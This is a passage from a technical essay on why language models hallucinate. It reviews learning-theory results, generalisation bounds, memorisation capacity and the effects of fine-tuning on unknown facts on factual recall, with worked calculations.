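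Imamura says he has proved no new theorem about computation and that his result doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate. As with the diagonal argument, the infinitely many unanswered questions might make up a tiny share of what people ask. When a chatbot declines to give a stranger's birthday, the cause is missing data rather than a limit of computation.

### Saying only true things, but not all of them

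So far the model has had to answer whatever question it was asked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set the easier task of producing new statements that are true. In their game, an opponent picks the hidden set from a list of candidates that the generator knows, then reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each one, the generator tries to name a number in the set that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. Nobody tells it whether it was right. The generator succeeds if it makes no more mistakes after some finite point.

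Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones, and, for every whole number a, the set of whole numbers from a upward. If the opponent reveals 5, the generator can safely name 6, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6. If it always adds one to the largest number it has seen, it never makes a mistake.

Mark Gold showed in 1967, for a wide range of problems, that working out *which* set the opponent picked is impossible in general. For example, the opponent can reveal 5, 6, 7 and so on until the learner guesses "5 and upward". The learner must eventually guess this, because it might be the answer. The opponent then reveals 4 and continues upward until the learner guesses "4 and upward", then reveals 3, and so on. The opponent eventually reveals every whole number, so the correct answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner has guessed something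 else infinitely often.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is still possible for any list of infinite candidate sets, even if the list itself is infinite. Generating from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. If "all integers" comes first in the list and the hidden set is "1 and upward", every example fits the first candidate, so the generator never moves on and may keep naming negative numbers.

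At each step, their method looks further down the list and keeps a candidate only if it fits the examples and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that fits them. It then names a number from the last candidate kept. Any candidate listed before the hidden set that lacks one of its members is eventually ruled out, when the opponent reveals that member. Once all such candidates are ruled out, the method keeps the hidden set, and any later candidate it keeps lies inside the hidden set. Every number it names from then on is therefore correct, even though the method never identifies which candidate is the hidden set.

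This result is encouraging because it suggests that producing language need not involve producing falsehoods. But the generator may make many mistakes before it becomes reliable, and it can't detect when that has happened. It also has a lot of freedom in what it produces. In the toy problem, it can keep naming larger numbers forever without determining whether −10 is in the set, which may be the only thing a user wants to know. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts that the generator must complete.

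The generator gives up breadth, meaning how much of the truth it can express, in exchange for reliability. If the hidden set is "all whole numbers", a generator that always adds one to the largest number it has seen will never name a negative number once it has seen a positive one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of the outputs it should.

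Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied when this loss is unavoidable. Generating with breadth is harder than generating correctly, and under some definitions it is as hard as identifying the hidden set. One strict definition requires the generator to settle on a range of outputs that matches the hidden set exactly, and the toy problem shows why this is hard. As before, the opponent can wait until the generator's range is "5 and upward" and then reveal 4. A generator can avoid error by naming only numbers above those it has seen, but if it also tries to cover the smaller numbers, it risks naming some outside the set.

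### Why a detector needs examples of errors

A second program might check whether a generator hallucinates, leaving the generator free to produce a wide range of statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a checker that learns only from true statements can do this exactly when the hidden set can be identified.

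Suppose the generator can name any whole number, positive or negative. It hallucinates if the hidden set is "5 and upward", but not if the set is "all whole numbers". The opponent reveals 5, 6, 7 and so on until the checker reports that the generator hallucinates, then reveals 4 and continues upward until the checker reports this again, then does the same with 3, and so on. The opponent eventually reveals every whole number, so the generator never hallucinates, but the checker reports infinitely often that it does.

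The problem goes away if the checker is also given wrong examples, labelled as wrong. It can then pass the generator until it is given a number labelled "not in the set" that the generator would produce. If such a number exists, it will eventually turn up among the examples, and the checker's verdict will be right from then on. If not, the verdict was right from the start. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every list of candidates, and think it helps to explain why human feedback is so useful in training chatbots.

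However, the theorem assumes that the checker eventually sees every possible statement with a correct label. Until the checker sees one of the generator's errors, it gives the same verdict as it would for a generator that makes none. It also decides only whether the generator ever hallucinates, whereas a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a checker would need in practice, and what happens if some of the labels are wrong.

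## Whether the theory of generalisation needs to change

The impossibility proofs apply to every learner, so no new theory of generalisation will get around them. A new theory might still help with the errors that models make on ordinary questions. Li and colleagues argued that generalisation error does not separate models that hallucinate from models that don't, and concluded that a new theory was needed. Theorists had already argued for years about whether the results of the randomisation test required one.

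### What followed the randomisation test

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with a short survey of the work it had prompted. They also proposed the experiment as a general test for theories, because a measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot explain generalisation.

Some of the new work looked for the explanation in the kinds of solution that gradient descent favours. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm, or roughly the smallest weights overall. But a small norm is a poor predictor of performance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one simple model had a norm of about 220 and misclassified 1.2% of new images. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 and lowered the error rate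 to 0.6%.

Other researchers revised the U-shaped curve in the textbooks. As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues still thought a full mathematical account was some way off.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees with the title of Zhang et al. (2017), *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did."

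### The case that the old theory is enough

The traditional advice was to choose from a small set of possible models, so that none of them could fit noise. Wilson would rather keep a huge set and prefer its simpler members. His example is a polynomial with powers up to the 150th, trained with a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalty keeps the curve close to a straight line. If the data are pure noise, the curve bends to pass through every point. The Inception network also fitted noise in the randomisation test, and this behaviour is well understood in polynomials.

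The theory he has in mind is decades old. It asks how far you can compress the trained network, and ignores what the network might have learned from other data. Suppose you can describe the network in b bits, using a code that you chose before seeing the data. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − q,

R[f] ≤ R_S[f] + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/q)) / 2n)

As before, R[f] is the error rate on new examples and R_S[f] the rate on the n training examples.

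The proof starts with a single network chosen in advance. The chance that, by luck, it does better on the training data than on new data by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). There are at most 2^b networks with b-bit descriptions, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most 2^b × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to q and solving for ε gives the square root.

The bound passes the randomisation test. A random label from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the 50,000 labels in CIFAR10 carry about 166,000. A network that reproduces them all must contain that much information, because anyone with the network and the images could recover the labels. The square root in the bound is then at least 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing, which is the right result for random labels. If a network trained on true labels compresses to 5,000 bits, the same formula limits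 its generalisation error to about 19 percentage points.

Real networks do compress. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of weights. The bound belongs to a related family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds, and he complains that the 2021 survey gave this family a single sentence.

Wilson seems right that the randomisation test refuted only the part of learning theory that judges a network by everything it could have learned. But the bound takes the network's compressed size as given, measured after training, so it doesn't explain why training finds networks that compress so well. Wilson suggests that such networks vastly outnumber the bad ones among those that fit the data, but he says it is a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem to favour them more strongly. Much theoretical work therefore remains, but none of it requires abandoning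 the old theory.

For hallucination, it matters more which kinds of data can be compressed. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two kinds of number sequence, one generated by short formulas and the other random. When the researchers stored the weights with less and less precision, the models forgot the random sequences far sooner than the patterned ones. Arbitrary facts resemble the random sequences, since no short rule generates a thousand strangers' birthdays. A theory based on compression therefore explains why models learn grammar well, but it gives no reason to expect them to remember birthdays.

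### Why accuracy requires memorising rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed why a good learner should not ignore what it has seen only once.

In his model, data come from many groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and most are rare. The learner often cannot predict a group's label until it has seen an example. In a training set of n examples, some groups appear exactly once. If such a group makes up around one in n of all cases, it will probably come up again, and remembering its label will help. If it is much rarer than that, remembering the label is unlikely to help. The learner cannot tell from a single example how rare the group is, so it has to memorise both kinds of label to avoid missing the useful ones.

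Feldman also worked out the cost of not doing so. Let α be the frequency of a group. Then the average frequency of the groups that appear exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

because the chance of seeing a group exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Each singleton that a learner gets wrong in its own training data adds at least τ₁ to its expected error on new data, compared with the best possible learner.

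Suppose there are 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, and the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Feldman finds that τ₁ is about 0.47/n and that singletons make up about 17% of the examples. Getting them all wrong would raise the error by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common labels, some guesses would be right anyway, which reduces the increase to Feldman's figure of about 7 points.

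The best possible learner in this example still has an error rate of about 15%. You can calculate this from the singleton rate. About 17% of new examples come from groups that never appeared in training, and a guess among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time. Memorising the singletons lowers the error rate by 7 percentage points, to about 15%. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that memorising helps, and Kalai and Vempala's claim that it can't remove all errors.

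Feldman measures how much a model memorises an example as its chance of getting the example right when trained with it, minus its chance when trained without it. If a model gives a stranger's birthday correctly 95% of the time after training on a notice about it, and one time in 365 without the notice, the difference is about 0.95. For the capital of France, the difference is close to zero, because removing one sentence about it from the training data makes almost no difference to the model's answer. On average, this difference equals the generalisation error.

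So a model that has learned a thousand strangers' birthdays should have a large generalisation error on birthdays, like Lamini's model on its random strings. It could close the gap between its training and test error only by forgetting the birthdays it learned. Li and colleagues were right that a small generalisation error is the wrong target for arbitrary facts, but Feldman had explained why five years earlier, using ordinary statistical theory.

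By Feldman's argument, a learner that sees one label for a rare group should memorise it if it is more likely right than any other, even though some such labels are wrong. By the same reasoning, a language model that reads a single false sentence about an obscure person should usually learn it, which is a problem for truthfulness. Feldman's model also requires the learner to answer every question, so it does not show whether abstaining would be better.

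The amount of memorisation that real data require is less certain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports experiments on images and language that support the need for memorisation, but says it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets.

### What the guarantees for language models cover

For years, language models were too large for compression bounds to be useful. The bounds were vacuous, meaning that a model picking tokens at random would satisfy them. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each document as one training example, and had to compress their models so severely that the models wrote ungrammatical text.

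The 2024 paper counts tokens instead of documents, which makes n enormously larger. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof handles each one given the text before it. This allows much milder compression. The researchers took published versions of Llama 2 with about two bits per weight, and measured them on 1.2 trillion tokens of text:

| Model | Upper bound on average loss (bits per token) | Upper bound on how often the top choice of token is wrong |
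|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The loss is measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), so a loss of 4.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the correct token, compared with about 1 in 32,000 for a random guess. This is a meaningful guarantee about a usable model, and it is evidence against the idea that such models only recite their training data.

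The largest model has the weakest guarantee because its description is ten times as long as the smallest one's, while the amount of text is the same. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, show that the guarantee should improve with size if developers increase the training text in proportion. For a typical model, they estimate a bound on the generalisation error of about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

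Now suppose that 0.1% of the tokens in a corpus state rare facts. One model knows them all, so its loss on those tokens is 0. A second model has lost them, and its loss there is 5 nats, which means that it gives the right token a probability of less than 1%. Everything else about the two models is the same. The difference in average loss is

0.001 × 5 = 0.005 nats

The second model would hallucinate about nearly every rare fact if it answered, yet its average loss is almost the same as the first model's. A bound of 1.8 nats is 360 times larger than the difference, so it can't distinguish the two models. Tighter bounds would be of limited help, because a bound on average loss does not determine where the errors occur.

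A second limitation of the token-level bounds is that they cover only what might come next after passages in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not cover new contexts, and a question about someone the model has never read about is a new context.

### Bounding hallucination directly

The obvious response is to bound the rate of hallucination instead of the loss. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, does this by scoring each answer 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't. The average score on users' questions is the hallucination risk, R_hall. Since this is just another error rate, the standard PAC-Bayes bound applies:

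average R_hall ≤ average rate on n checked answers + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/q)) / 2n)

You choose P, a probability distribution over models, before seeing the data. Q is another distribution over models that describes the result of training. KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved from P to Q. For a single compressed model, it is essentially the length of the model's description, as in Wilson's bound.

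The mathematics is fine, but the bound needs scores that pretraining text doesn't include, so someone has to supply them. The bound also assumes a judge who can tell whether any answer is false, and the checked questions must come from the same source as the users' questions. Gumaan concedes that it is hard to choose a sensible P and calculate the KL term for a large network, and describes the bound as "mostly conceptual".

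A rough calculation shows how conceptual it is. A model with seven billion weights at two bits each has a description of 14 billion bits, or about 9.7 billion nats. To bring the square root down to 0.05, you would need

n ≈ 9.7 × 10⁹ / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹²

or about two trillion fact-checked answers. If P is centred on the model as it was before fine-tuning, only the changes count and the number falls, perhaps a great deal. But there is a much cheaper method. If you keep the test questions out of training, you no longer have to allow for all the models that training might have produced. The KL term disappears, and about 600 checked answers give the same five-point margin with 95% confidence. For anyone who wants to know how often a model hallucinates, learning theory recommends an ordinary test.

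Both methods only use the rate of false answers on checked questions to bound the rate on new ones. If the model gives false answers to 20% of the checked questions, then under the bound, the rate on new ones is probably no more than 25%, but this does not improve the model.

### Explaining, predicting and removing errors

A theory might explain why models hallucinate, predict which answers will be false, or show how to remove the false answers. It can do some of these without the others. Existing theory explains why a model guesses a stranger's birthday and predicts that the guess will almost certainly be wrong, but it cannot supply the correct date.

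Prediction is where new theory has made the most progress lately. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications. An automated system checked the titles, authors, dates and other details, and scored each reference from 0 to 1. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, the scores roughly followed

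quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is now the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many weights raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, and ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across the families.

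The formula comes from an account of storage rather than generalisation. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. The model recalls a fact if its signal is stronger than the interference. Smith and colleagues say that their data fit this account but do not rule out others.

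Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in scores, and 74% to 94% within a single model family. That is impressive for two variables, but the formula gives every reference on a topic the same prediction, so it can't identify the false ones in a list of ten. The models were also told to give only the list, so the scores reflect what happens when a model has little room to express doubt.

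Predicting how a model will handle a single fact will probably require more than knowing how often its subject is mentioned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted what they had memorised. The models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned subjects, but the effect varied between models, and rewording the question could change it substantially.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examine 2,150 individual facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model also correctly answers four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. The best models had encoded 95% to 98% of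 the facts, yet failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without writing out reasoning first.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since encoding requires only one success in two tasks while knowledge requires four out of four. Developers also probably make sure to include Wikipedia in the training data, so the result doesn't show that models have encoded the contents of a single obituary. The method can be used to diagnose errors but not to predict them, because the researchers need the right answer before they can classify a fact.

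Still, whether a better theory could help remove an error depends on the error's cause. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. A better theory of how models store and retrieve facts could lead to a model that makes fewer of these recall errors. If a fact was never in the training data, developers could at most use the theory to determine when the model needs to look something up or decline to answer.

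## Whether training facts to near-zero loss removes hallucination

To fix a poorly stored fact, Li and colleagues kept training on it until the loss was close to zero. This could go wrong because the facts may not fit in the model, or because storing them may make its answers to other questions worse.

### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on facts they had made up at random. (This Li did not work on the Lamini paper.) Each made-up person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. A random choice among D equally likely values carries log₂ D bits of information, so it is possible to calculate how much there is to learn about each person:

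log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 + 1 ≈ 48 bits

The terms are for the date, city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. The place of work adds no bits because the employer determines it. The name adds a few more bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on facts about up to 20 million such people, and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to predict the facts as well as it did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per weight, almost regardless of their size or shape. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights can store the facts about just under four million of these people.

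With 100 exposures to each fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored only a twentieth as much about the useful facts, even though each fact still appeared 100 times. With a special marker before each useful passage, they stored half as much as they did without the junk. These results support Li and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary pretraining stores rare facts badly, since much of the web is junk.

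Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with a different task. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. They measured memorisation as the number of bits the trained model saved in encoding the sequences. As they added sequences, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at twice the precision raised this only to about 3.8.

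A model can store most of the information in a fact and still usually get the fact wrong. If training raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4, the model has stored 9 of the 11 bits needed to identify it, but a token sampled from the model's predictions will still be wrong three times in four.

A later experiment in the same style, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), reached only about 0.8 bits per weight, though it does not present this as a limit.

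These figures are a problem for the claim that two billion added weights would let a model recall at least a billion facts precisely. Li and colleagues illustrate a fact with a product code of 32 random characters. If each character is a capital letter or a digit, a code carries 32 × log₂ 36, or about 165 bits. At 2 bits per weight, two billion weights can hold

(2 × 10⁹ × 2) / 165 ≈ 24 million codes

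The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Bits per weight | Codes in two billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 44 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 24 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 12 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 9 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures among junk | 0.05 | 0.6 million |

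Lamini trained for about 100 epochs, so 12 million is probably the fairest comparison. These estimates come from models trained from scratch, and weights added to a frozen model may store more or less. But no training method could store a billion codes. If each weight is 16 bits, two billion weights contain 32 billion bits, which is enough for about 190 million codes even if every bit is used perfectly. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with more weights than facts can represent any set of facts, but this is true only if each weight can be infinitely precise. At 2 bits per weight, a billion facts could fit if each took only 4 bits, which is enough to choose between 16 possible answers.

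Still, 12 million codes would cover every product at most companies, so Lamini's practical proposal, to memorise a chosen list, looks feasible under the capacity estimates.

A model's limited storage rules out near-zero loss on a whole corpus. Li and colleagues put Llama 2's loss after a trillion tokens at about 1.75 nats per token, which is about 2.5 bits per token, or 2.5 trillion bits in total. At 3.6 bits per weight, its seven billion weights can hold about 25 billion bits, a hundredth as much. Learning better general patterns would remove some of the loss without using much storage, but a lot of ordinary text is unpredictable. The facts alone may be too many for most models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights and 100 epochs.

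### What learning new facts does to old ones

Researchers had suspected for years that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. If people write training answers using knowledge the model lacks, it may learn to answer whether or not it knows.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first sorted questions by how well the model knew the answers, asking each question after ten different sets of worked examples. A fact was well known if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten sets, and unknown if the model never got it right, even in 16 random draws per set.

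They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these facts and tested it on questions it had not been trained on. The table shows its accuracy on well-known facts when training stopped at the best point (after 5 to 10 epochs) and when it continued for 50 epochs, by which time the model had fitted its training data completely.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Stopped early | Trained to a full fit |
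|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts only | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| A natural mixture, 36% unknown | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model always gave an answer, so every drop in accuracy in the table is a rise in false answers. After it was trained to fit unknown facts fully, it gave wrong answers on 44% of the facts it had previously recalled reliably. Training on the natural mixture reduced accuracy far less.

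Stopping early avoided most of the damage because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. By the best stopping point, it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Early stopping is therefore useful to a developer who wants to teach a format or a style, but not to one who wants the model to store the new facts.

The damage also spread to unrelated subjects. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning a habit of answering without knowledge. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports a version of this view. It reports that when fine-tuned models are asked about something wholly unfamiliar, their wrong answers tend to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar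 examples in the fine-tuning data.

According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such results into account when it trained Llama 3, the model Lamini used, by keeping its instruction examples consistent with what the model had already learned.

### Whether the damage comes from a habit or from interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the format, then fell by 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. In two models with seven and eight billion weights, final accuracy was 11 or 12 points lower than after training on known facts alone. So the finding holds across several model families, but none of these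 experiments used a model released in 2025 or 2026.

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of answering is the main cause. They taught the smallest model made-up facts of the form "X is in Greece" and varied what X looked like. In one version X was a plausible place name such as "Bergadena", made from parts of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", and in another it was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions train the model to answer questions about unknown places, so a habit of answering should do equal harm in each.

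With a million new facts, the place names cost the model 38 points of accuracy on known facts, and the identifiers cost it 4. The model learned all million facts in both cases. A shortage of space should also have affected both versions equally. Two further versions, with 10,000 facts each, replaced one or two pieces of each place name with pieces of an identifier:

| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
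|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Place name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Place name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity scores measure how closely the model's internal representations of the names align before fine-tuning. A score of 1 would mean the representations point in the same direction.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it, and the model answers by combining the key with a matrix of stored associations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the matrix so that Bergadena's key leads to "Greece". The same change also moves the answer for Milan towards "Greece", by an amount proportional to

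(learning rate) × (overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan)

One such push is harmless, but thousands can move "Greece" above "Italy". Facts with a larger margin should last longer.

The theory predicts the order of the four rows correctly, but its formula doesn't fit if you take the similarity scores literally. Under the formula, forgetting should grow with the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. That is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, for a million identifiers, and about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000, for 10,000 place names. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of 4 points and the place names caused a drop of 10. Part of the similarity is probably common to almost all names and does no damage. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

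The harm is also largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, kept a frozen copy of it, and then trained it on the new facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. The model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary training, and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well. In a test with ordinary instruction data, the same method cut the loss of factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

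The type of fact a developer adds may matter too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that hallucination depends more on how unfamiliar the facts of one type are than on the overall share of new facts, and that adding some known facts late in training helps.

### Why Lamini reported little damage

Lamini found that its models memorised random strings and still answered other questions correctly. This probably doesn't contradict the evidence above, because Lamini measured something different.

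Training on meaningless answers can still interfere with real knowledge, so Lamini's gibberish answers do not seem to explain its result. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the countries with random labels and used place names as subjects, the loss was 41 points, slightly more than with real countries. The subject of the question determined the damage, and Lamini left its questions in ordinary English.

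Lamini's adapters, which had 32 columns, don't explain much of it either. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the model lost about 12 points with 16-column adapters and about 10 with 64-column adapters, compared with 15 with full fine-tuning. Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, but they are switched on when the model answers.

The number of facts is a better explanation. Lamini's appendix describes training on part of TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. Kaplan and colleagues found drops of several points even with a thousand place names, but a drop of that size would hardly show in six sample answers. It might not show in MMLU scores either, because a model can still pick the right answer from a list after losing the ability to recall it unaided. Gekhman and colleagues asked for the facts directly and counted the failures.

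Product catalogues are therefore a worrying case. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question concerns a cheese dip called "Gouda Life" and the answer is a random code. A catalogue full of such products pairs name-like subjects with random answers, the combination that caused a 41-point drop at a million facts. A developer could reduce the damage with a penalty like Kaplan and colleagues', or by switching off the memory experts for unrelated questions, but Lamini published no test of how often its selector would switch them off correctly.

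### Facts that the model has half learned

The proposal to store facts more firmly has better support when the facts were already in the model's training data. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of made-up people. They tested each model on new sentences about the same people, so that it could not succeed by reciting its training text. This is a stricter test than near-zero training loss, which a model can reach by memorising one wording of each fact.

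In one experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people were celebrities who appeared more often than the rest. After pretraining, the model knew the celebrities well but got only about 50% of the facts about everyone else right. Further training on the less famous people raised that to nearly 70%, without the sudden loss of older knowledge that occurs when the model is trained on new people. Li and colleagues would predict this result. The facts were in the pretraining data, but the model had stored some of them badly, and more training improved its recall.

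Half-learned facts are also the most easily lost. Kaplan and colleagues tracked facts that a model got right with some sets of worked examples and wrong with others. As their smallest model learned unknown facts, its accuracy on the half-learned ones fell from about 64% to 43%, more than its accuracy on well-known facts did.

A developer therefore needs to know which facts were already in a model's training data. Gekhman and colleagues' sorting method ran the model 170 times per question, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a chosen list of questions.

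### Confidence about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also followed how recall develops during pretraining. The model first learned which answers are common, such as which universities people often attend. Its performance then plateaued, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. During the plateau, the model developed the internal connections that link a name to the details that follow. It began to learn facts about individuals only after the plateau.

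As soon as it did, it also began to give confident, wrong answers about people who were not in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues detected this by comparing its loss with that of an ideal model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. For a stranger's birthday, the ideal model's loss is about 5.9. Suppose that another model puts 90% of its probability on one wrong date and spreads the rest over the other 364. Its loss is

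−ln(0.1 / 364) ≈ 8.2

Before the model could recall facts about individuals, its loss on people absent from the training data was close to that of the ideal model. Once it could recall facts about people in the training data, its loss on absent people rose above that level. The model had no more information about absent people than the ideal model did, and its loss was higher because it assigned high probability to wrong answers.

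This is evidence against the idea that hallucination is a stage that ends with more training, because the wrong answers appeared when the model began to recall facts. Zucchet and colleagues also tried gradually adding people during training, much as real corpora keep introducing new names. This should have penalised confident guesses, but the model's confidence about people outside its training data hardly changed, so repeated training on the same people does not seem to be the only cause. Their main models had only 44 million weights and were trained only on biographies, so the effect may be weaker in a large model trained on text that expresses uncertainty in many forms.

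Fine-tuning on new people also made the model's performance on the people it had learned in pretraining collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial fall. A tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention behaved much the same way, which suggests new associations were overwriting old ones, as in Kaplan and colleagues' account.

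### Giving facts their own memory

If new facts interfere with old ones, it makes sense to store them in separate weights, as Lamini-1 did with its memory experts. Allen-Zhu and Li's work suggests that this need not waste much space. They tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its weights for each token, but its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total number of weights.

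Other designs build a large lookup table into the model. In Meta's memory layers, the model turns the text so far into a query and compares it with a large set of keys. Each key has a value, which is a list of numbers learned in training, and the layer adds a weighted mixture of the values of the best-matching keys to its calculation. To save time, the layer builds each key from two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves make a million keys, but the layer compares its query with only the 2,000 halves.

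DeepSeek's Engram uses the most recent tokens to look up rows in a table. A fixed formula turns a short run of tokens, such as a name, into row numbers, and the model uses the rest of the context to decide how much weight to give those rows. Because the formula gives the row numbers directly, the table can be very large without slowing the lookup.

Both designs add storage with little extra computation, so they could help a model recall more facts. But a higher score on factual questions does not always mean fewer false answers, as OpenAI's comparison of two models on SimpleQA showed. To judge whether a lookup memory reduces hallucination, you would need to count false answers separately and include questions whose answers are not in the table.

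For such a question, Meta's search still finds the best-matching keys, which may belong to people with similar names. Engram's formula still gives a row number, even if training has put nothing useful in that row. The model could learn to ignore a poor match, but that requires training on poor matches as well as good ones.

Storing other facts more firmly also does almost nothing to help with these questions. When Gekhman and colleagues trained their model until it fully fit thousands of unknown facts, it answered 3.2% of questions about other unknown facts correctly, compared with 0.6% when they stopped early.

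Zucchet and colleagues' models were too confident about people who weren't in their training data, but they were still more confident about people who were. A developer could use that difference in confidence to teach a model when to abstain.

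## Whether models can be trained and scored to say they do not know

Whether a model abstains when its confidence is low depends partly on what its developers reward. Most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for an honest "I don't know".

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

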